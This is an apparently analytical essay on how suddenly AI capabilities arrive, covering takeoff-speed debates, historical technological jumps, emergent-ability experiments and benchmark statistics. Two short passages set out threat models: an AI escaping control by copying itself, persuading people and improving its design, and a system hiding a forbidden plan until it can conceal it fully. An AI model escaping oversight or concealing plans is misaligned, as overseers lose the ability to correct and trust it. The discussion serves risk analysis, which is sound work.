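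The cost of experiments gives Byrnes some support. One reader estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that this much computation cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years. Many small groups could afford that, so if someone found a better algorithm, there might already be plenty of hardware to run it. But the reader didn't think such considerations alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

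### A test in economic doublings

To tell who was right, Christiano proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, far faster than anything in modern history. Past growth has mostly followed the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

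*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. AI can improve steadily for years while it is still too small a part of the economy to affect the total.

A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which human output stays at 100 units while AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1 unit, so the total rose from about 101 to 200 over those four years, just short of doubling. Any growth in human output would complete a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as slow.

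If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 50 units and takes the total from 150 to 300. Over the four years before that, the total rose by only about half, so the takeoff counts as fast. But AI output grew at a constant rate in both cases. The test measures how suddenly the economy changes, which can differ from how suddenly AI improves.

Yudkowsky objected to using output at all. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep the economy close to its usual path until AI became powerful enough to get around them. Furman's finding that AI had small effects on productivity in late 2026, when it could already do a good deal of skilled work, gives this objection some support. Yudkowsky also argued, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to plot,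 even if it did not look smooth at the time.

### How often past technologies jumped

Both sides appeal to history, and AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies advance suddenly. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress and looked for historical data on related measures. At each new data point, they estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new point represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

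Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, it has gained 200 units in 5 years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps:

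- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, counted separately
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- nuclear weapons
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

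About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. A trend had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a jump in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Grace had previously thought them less common.

Sudden jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in AI Impacts' sample, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* describes the frequency it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends. A separate list of sudden advances, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, includes eight that AI Impacts had also studied, and AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three of them. A comment on that list warned that its entries were also promising candidates, and that some categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies that never jumped.

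Whether progress appears to jump also depends heavily on what is measured. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives rose from roughly half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But it isn't clear that they made explosive power cheaper, so a graph of cost may show no jump. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. Grace also found fewer jumps in measures of a technology's main purpose than in measures of its secondary features, though this was only a first impression. It fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother where people are working hard to improve something.

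A jump often marked the start of a faster trend. Of fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had a jump at one of the changes. For example, physicists understood the existing theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new material reached more than 90, and by 1988 related materials had reached about 125. If AI followed this pattern, one surprising advance would be a reason to expect more.

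Only two of the trends concerned AI, which is too few to establish a base rate for it. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and that trend was short.

A bigger problem with applying the base rate to AI is that the study measured each jump by how many years of progress it equalled at the earlier rate. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a year of progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a large jump by AI Impacts' definition would be a hundred such gaps at once. A jump of two or three gaps would barely count in the study, but it could disrupt a company's safety plans. AI also has many capabilities that could jump. If each averaged one large jump per thousand years, a hundred independent capabilities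 would have about a 10% chance of at least one large jump in any year.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI will probably change the world a great deal before AGI arrives, because large jumps are rare. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the rarity of large jumps is much weaker evidence that the earlier changes will come slowly enough for people to adjust.

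### Smooth progress across a threshold

Some of the ten jumps came from technologies that had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster over the sixteen years after that flight, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

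Ballistic missiles followed the same pattern. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace noted that anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. A sudden effect can therefore be predictable if people measure the right thing beforehand.

AI could cross thresholds in a similar way, because steady gains in ability can carry the success rate on a task quickly through the steep part of its S-shaped curve. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, gave the example of chess programs, which gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades. He wrote that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later. But going from a 90% score to a 10% score takes a change of about 760 Elo points, or fifteen years at that rate,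 so either computers improved faster than usual in that decade or the example somewhat exaggerates the speed of the change. Even so, fifteen years is a short time to go from nearly always losing to nearly always winning, and AI systems now improve at many tasks much faster than chess programs did.

This argument explains how one capability can arrive abruptly. Several capabilities would cross their thresholds at the same time only if they depended on the same underlying ability and were about equally difficult.

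Danger can also depend on a combination of capabilities. To escape human control, an AI system might need to copy itself onto other computers, persuade people to help it and improve its own design. If it needs all three, its chance of success is limited by the weakest, as in Dafoe's formula. If the system becomes very persuasive before it can copy itself, its developers have time to study the persuasion and prepare defences. If they don't use that time, the system will already be extremely persuasive when it learns to copy itself, so the danger can appear suddenly even though the capabilities arrived separately. This is especially likely if nobody knew which capabilities to watch.

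Yudkowsky added that a system's behaviour can change faster than its abilities. A system that could hide only 95% of a forbidden plan would have a good reason not to try it. A small gain in skill that let it hide the whole plan would remove that reason, and its behaviour might turn from good to bad. This applies only to systems that have such plans and can judge their chances of being caught, but for those systems past good behaviour would be poor evidence of how the next version would behave.

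Progress can also be continuous and still be too fast to manage. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

### Moravec's prediction about order

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This early observation about which capabilities would come first became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and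 it feels hard because people aren't especially good at it.

Recent results fit Moravec's order quite well. GPT-5 was much better at mathematics than at visual processing. The systems Prunty and colleagues examined did worst at object permanence, which babies begin to develop in their first year. But the order was a poor guide to the 2010s, when AI learned some kinds of perception, such as recognising faces, well before it could answer simple common-sense questions, use language fluently or do advanced mathematics.

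The supply of training data may explain this mixed record better than evolution does. The internet holds a huge amount of text and labelled pictures, but few detailed recordings of how it feels to fold a shirt. In that case, robots have a separate bottleneck and could catch up quickly once simulations or the robots themselves produced enough data. If Moravec's evolutionary explanation is right, more data would help less, because the task itself is harder.

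Byrnes expects neither to matter in the end. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone first doing a research project, and Byrnes thinks a sufficiently general AI would do the same. Moravec's order would then apply to language models only until a different algorithm replaced them.

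## Training experiments: do abilities appear suddenly, and in what order

Researchers can directly test how abruptly language models gain abilities, a question that theory and history can't settle. They can train a series of models that differ only in size, or save copies of one model as it trains, and then give every model or copy the same tasks. Most of these experiments test how abruptly a single ability arrives, and a few also show the order in which abilities appear.

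### Reports of sudden abilities

By 2022, scaling laws predicted the overall error of language models well, but scores on particular tasks were harder to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above that level, so the rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

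One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models started to succeed only at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

Even the largest GPT-3 model, when given one example, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much compute. A lack of improvement as models grow is therefore only weak evidence that a method will never work.

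Wei and colleagues pointed out that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

### The scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if all ten are correct. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*¹⁰.

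| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a model's per-token accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.7, it would make 40% fewer errors, but its score on questions that require ten correct tokens in a row would rise only from 0.1% to 3%. At 0.5, the model has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of only 100 questions and so appearing to lack the ability completely.

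Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged. One mistake in a sum often leads to another, and when errors cluster in some answers, more of the others are completely correct. The formula then underestimates the score, although the curve can keep the same general shape.

The researchers tested the explanation in three ways. The first test used four models from the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, success on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

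The second test used BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken many examples. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. That percentage depends partly on how often the benchmark uses each rule, but the jumps the researchers examined disappeared when they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns.

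For the third test, the researchers made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported such jumps, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule. This is good evidence that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but it doesn't show that every jump has this cause.

Many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run. If an AI system has to complete ten steps in a row to break into a network, the harsh score measures what matters to the victims, which is whether the break-in succeeds. The danger can therefore rise abruptly even if the system's skill at each step improves gradually, though measuring the steps separately might give some warning.

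Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that larger models gave the right answers higher probabilities even while scores stayed flat. But this didn't explain why scores rose when they did, or let anyone predict the scale at which they would rise.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some thresholds remain even with gentler scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's scores on 12 sets of questions with its loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained more briefly scored about the same if they had the same loss.

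On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, at which point they gave the correct next token a probability of about 11% on (geometric) average. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (school maths problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

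To check whether the scoring rule caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability each model gave to the right answer. The threshold remained, as it did when they used the Brier score. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argued that this didn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task.

The four sets differ in language, subject and form of answer, so their common threshold suggests that they depend on a shared ability, much as hacking and biology depend on a shared input in the earlier example. But once the models passed the threshold, their scores climbed gradually. An ability can therefore be emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, meaning that the scores of weaker models don't predict it, and still take a long time to become reliable.

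The value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later research in which loss corresponded to ability even across different model designs, as long as the training data stayed the same. It also reports that choosing the score carefully makes progress less irregular, but not completely regular.

### The role of chance

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one model at each size, so some of their jumps may be due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting state and the order in which it sees its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers.

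At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. If the chance of success were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, a researcher who trained one model per size would see only a success or a failure each time, so the graph could show a sudden jump or even a decline, depending on luck.

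The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring rule alone didn't create the groups. They also found that highly successful runs appeared only once the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Most models of that size still failed, so a single series of models may jump only at a size much larger than the ability requires.

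Because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues reset the top layers of two small Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored almost zero. When questions made up 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25%, the score for guessing, or higher. Above 20%, every copy did at least about as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level when questions made up only 10% of the mixture. The copies that scored zero failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the experiment is better evidence about how models learn a format than about how they learn history or law.

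In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They studied Pythia, a family of research models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned it at very different points in training, though larger ones usually learned it earlier.

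Each successful model improved sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, these copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant numbers. Transferring the new attention patterns from 16 heads into the copy saved just before the change gave that copy most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the abrupt change was real and that learning which tokens to draw on had been the main obstacle. But these are very small models, and the main tests used a single example of each task.

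In line with these results, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, attributes many reported jumps partly to the choice of score or to tests that mix different tasks, and attributes others to real transitions during training.

### Forecasting scores from smaller models

An abrupt change is less dangerous if people can forecast it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. They treated S-shaped curves as unpredictable because these are hard to extend from their flat early part, so a more flexible formula might predict more than 39% of the tasks.

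The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one research team's models improved predictably, while the scores of another team's models rose and fell. The second team used fewer answer choices, among other differences.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, so it chooses correctly. If more training raises these to 4% and 6%, the model is twice as likely to write the right answer, but it now chooses the wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On a set of school science questions,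 the logarithm of the right answer's probability was closely correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. The right answer's probability relative to the other options was closely correlated with compute for only 40%.

Switching to the Brier score made little difference. This weakens the argument three of the same researchers had made a year earlier, that smoother scores make abilities predictable.

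Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better forecasts at Apple. They made 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a simple formula to scores on 12 benchmarks:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

Here *Q* is the model's accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, *C* is its training compute, and *A* and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so accuracy approaches 100%. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on GSM8K, was 5.6.

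They kept the ratio of data to model size fixed for this test, so their success doesn't contradict the finding that trends change with the setup. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula can predict how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when the first signs will appear. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from its earlier scores and its errors on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an S-shaped formula, but it too relies partly on earlier scores.

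Abilities that small models don't have at all are the most likely to surprise developers. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to forecast some of them by giving the small models hints. The hints were the beginning of a worked solution, a solution with some of the words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on the choice of each token. Without hints, the models in their main experiment scored close to zero on GSM8K until they reached about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of a solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

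Scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. The researchers could therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to both compute and hints, then use it to predict the score of a large model with no hint. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP and hints from a stronger model, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after adding models of up to 10²² FLOP.

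In May 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* pointed out that researchers hadn't tested earlier forecasting methods of this kind on hard reasoning problems such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Six months later, van Adrichem and colleagues included problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, in their tests. Across these and GSM8K, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

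These results weaken the claim that emergent abilities are inherently unpredictable. Small models may show useful evidence of an ability that ordinary tests miss because they are too hard. But the method requires worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for a capability nobody has seen before. The researchers also predicted the scores of models that had already been trained, and their main results left out families in which every model scored zero without hints.

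### Jumps without a larger model

A model can also gain abilities without getting larger. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has a model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues reported that this helped with multi-step problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters, trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Once a model was that large, anyone who learned the technique could immediately improve its answers. Safety testers who used only ordinary prompts would have underestimated what the model could do.

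Better methods can also lower the model size that an ability requires. One method of training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success, can produce sudden jumps in ability during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters made little progress on a set of programming puzzles for a long time and then improved rapidly. The same pattern appeared when the model wrote code to simulate bouncing balls, and when a 14-billion-parameter model from another family tried a different set of puzzles. When training on the first set of puzzles continued, the smaller model's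 performance collapsed.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains mathematically why a model can train on a task for so long before improving. Under simplifying assumptions, a model that trains on tasks of several lengths masters the shorter ones first. If the next length is much harder, the model gets almost no reward for a long time and then improves quickly. Most of its rare early rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it little.

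As in the ten-token example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds about once in three, so it gets far more useful feedback and improves faster. All-or-nothing scoring in this kind of training therefore changes what the model learns as well as how its progress looks on a graph, and giving partial credit when measuring the finished model wouldn't undo the delay in learning.

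The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* links the multi-step abilities of newer reasoning models to large-scale reinforcement learning and to the search they perform while answering. A graph of ability against model size therefore omits much of what determines when these models gain an ability.

### The order in which simple skills appear

Abilities can arrive abruptly, one at a time, while a model's overall error falls smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn very many separate skills, starting with those that reduce their error most. Learning each skill causes a small, sudden drop in error, but there are so many of these drops that the overall decline looks smooth. If this is right, the order in which models learn skills may be more informative than the overall error curve.

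In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested whether different models learn skills in the same order during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody plans lessons for the model at this stage, but their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis predicts that it will learn simple skills before combinations of them, in an order that is similar across models.

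The researchers studied nine models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One model, Amber, was trained mostly on ordinary language, while another, Crystal, was trained with a focus on computer code. The developers of all four families publish copies saved during training, and the researchers tested about 20 copies of each model, covering up to its first trillion tokens of training.

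The test had 91 tasks, of which 53 were simple and 38 combined simple operations. For example, one simple task was to turn "run" into "running", another was to put a word in capitals, and a combined task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". Answers had to match the correct one exactly. In the main comparison, a task counted as having emerged at the first saved copy of the model that got more than 80% of its questions right. This definition shows when a model became good at a task, but not how abruptly it improved.

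The models learned the tasks in roughly this order:

| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying, and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to | Repeat "gTpigTHK" |
| Changing between capital and small letters | "b" becomes "B" |
| Changing the form of a word | "child" becomes "children" |
| Translation and other tasks that need knowledge | "hello" becomes "bonjour" |
| Harder reasoning and many composite tasks | Add 3 and 4, then multiply by 2 |

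Liu and colleagues compared the orders using rank correlations, which are 1 when two models learn everything in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The comparison included a tenth model, a Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, which made 45 pairs of models. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64, for the smallest Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, to 0.93. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 despite their different training data.

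The agreement depended heavily on how the researchers defined emergence. With a threshold of 50% of questions right instead of 80%, the average correlation was 0.86. When the threshold was 80% of a model's own best score on the task, the average fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. Liu and colleagues argued that this relative threshold can be misleading. If a weak model never gets more than 10% of the questions right, it passes the threshold at 8%, before it can do the task. This is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. Still, the study found a common order only for becoming competent, with much less agreement on when models make most of their progress.

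The fixed threshold also makes it easier for two models' learning orders to agree. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. Hard tasks that both models failed therefore raised the correlation, even though the results don't show which of those tasks either model would have learned first.

Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases the composite emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words. The simple version may therefore have been harder, and people's judgment of which skill is basic doesn't always predict which one a model will learn first.

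The researchers then tried to reconstruct how a model had learned a composite task without using its scores on that task from training. They recorded the model's internal activity while it did each task correctly and looked for other tasks that produced similar activity. They used the scores on those tasks at each point in training to estimate the score on the composite. They did this for 26 composites.

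On average across the composite tasks, the estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in scores over time, depending on the model. In one OLMo-2 model, the figure was 99% for translating French into English capitals but only 51% for translating English into French capitals. Estimates based only on simple tasks had a higher average error for every model, which suggests that combining skills involves something the separate skills don't capture.

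This is impressive evidence that related skills develop together, but it is less useful as an early warning. To record the activity, the researchers needed a model that could already answer some of the composite's questions correctly. They also used scores on other tasks from the same point in training, so they weren't predicting later performance from earlier results.

### From simple skills to frontier agents

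A stable order among these skills doesn't guarantee one among the abilities of frontier agents, the most capable AI systems that act with some independence. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers tracked it through at most a trillion tokens of training. That took about 8 × 10²² FLOP by a standard approximation (six operations per parameter per token), roughly a quarter of the compute used to train the largest GPT-3 model in 2020.

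The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, so it isn't surprising that ten models all learned to copy a word before they learned to do several steps of arithmetic. The skills that matter for governance, such as finding flaws in software and designing experiments in biology, each combine many smaller skills, and neither of these two is clearly simpler. The order in which models learn skills could be unreliable when the skills are close in difficulty.

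All the models learned by predicting text, much of it similar. Frontier agents also train on tasks their developers choose, and they use software tools. A company that built thousands of practice problems in cybersecurity and none in biology could change which ability came first. The order the models shared in pretraining might still limit what a model can learn easily, but the company's decisions would also affect the order in which abilities arrive.

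The exceptions among composite tasks suggest that models sometimes learn a combination of skills before they pass the tests for its parts. If so, a developer who, reasonably enough, tests for the parts of a dangerous capability first couldn't rule out the whole capability just because a model fails those tests.

Reinforcement learning theory gives a better reason to expect one kind of order among agents. A model rewarded only for finishing a task should usually master shorter versions before longer ones. That order could hold within software and within biology without determining which field AI masters first.

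## Benchmark statistics: one general ability or many

If writing software and designing biology experiments draw on the same underlying ability, a model that is better at one should usually be better at the other. Researchers can check this for the abilities that benchmarks cover, because hundreds of models have scores on many of the same tests. Scores on different tests mostly rise together, but the capabilities behind them may still arrive at different times.

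### Reducing a table of scores

Suppose four models take three benchmarks.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 70% | 60% |

A model's mathematics score is 10 points below its coding score, so a single number covers both. Vision needs a separate number, because a model's coding score doesn't help predict whether its vision score is above or below average.

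Principal component analysis does the same for larger tables. The analyst first standardises each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that every benchmark contributes one unit of variance (a measure of how much scores differ). The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmarks that accounts for the most variance, and the second is the one that accounts for the most of what is left. In the example, coding and mathematics make up the first component, which accounts for two of the three units of variance (67%), and vision makes up the second, which accounts for the remaining unit (33%).

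These percentages depend on which benchmarks are in the table. If the table had ten coding and mathematics benchmarks that rose in step and still only one for vision, the first component would account for 10 units out of 11, or 91%, even though vision would be as independent as before.

Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark, such as the effect of an odd answer format, and attributes the variation that benchmarks share to hidden factors. If one factor accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers commonly use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that account for more variation than those found in tables of random data of the same size.

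### One scale from overlapping tests

Tables of benchmark scores have many gaps, since few models have been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues called their method a "Rosetta Stone" because it uses overlapping scores to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Suppose the success curve has a slope of 1 on two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model B scores 88%, which puts B about 2 units of ability above A. On the harder benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is about 2 units above B and therefore about 4 above A.

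With many models, such chains never agree perfectly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones overall. The scale needs a fixed point, because raising every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

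A single number per model accounts for benchmark scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The method is less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on these, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the difficulty estimates too high. Forecasts of when AI will master a new benchmark would then tend to be too late if they relied on these estimates.

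### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, on a scale with no maximum. Each model needs at least four benchmark results. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together, so an old model's score can shift slightly when new results come in.

From March 2023 to February 2025, the best models without explicit reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that the best of them have since gained 14 points a year. When OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the other line. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, although the uncertainty ranges of the two lines overlap.

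The start date of the acceleration is less clear. Ho and colleagues used a computer to choose the date, and the result was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Progress after that date was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Their method also produced false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, 5 points above the previous record. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. The new model was at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. A single result could be the start of faster progress or ordinary scatter, but this one is far smaller than what AI Impacts counts as a large jump.

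These comparisons assume that a 5-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends the scale to work that way, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each interval comes from the statistical model, as it does with IQ. A steady rise on the index can therefore accompany large or small changes in what AI can do.

### One factor among frontier models

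The index assumes a single dimension. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested whether the data support one, and whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that academic tests miss. The data came from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that gives every model the same tests. On July 6, 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each of which is a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores and chose 12 benchmarks. Four of these were economic:

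- GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of computer tasks done by typing commands
- τ³-Banking, which tests multi-step banking procedures
- τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software tools while dealing with a simulated customer

Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and the main results come from these.

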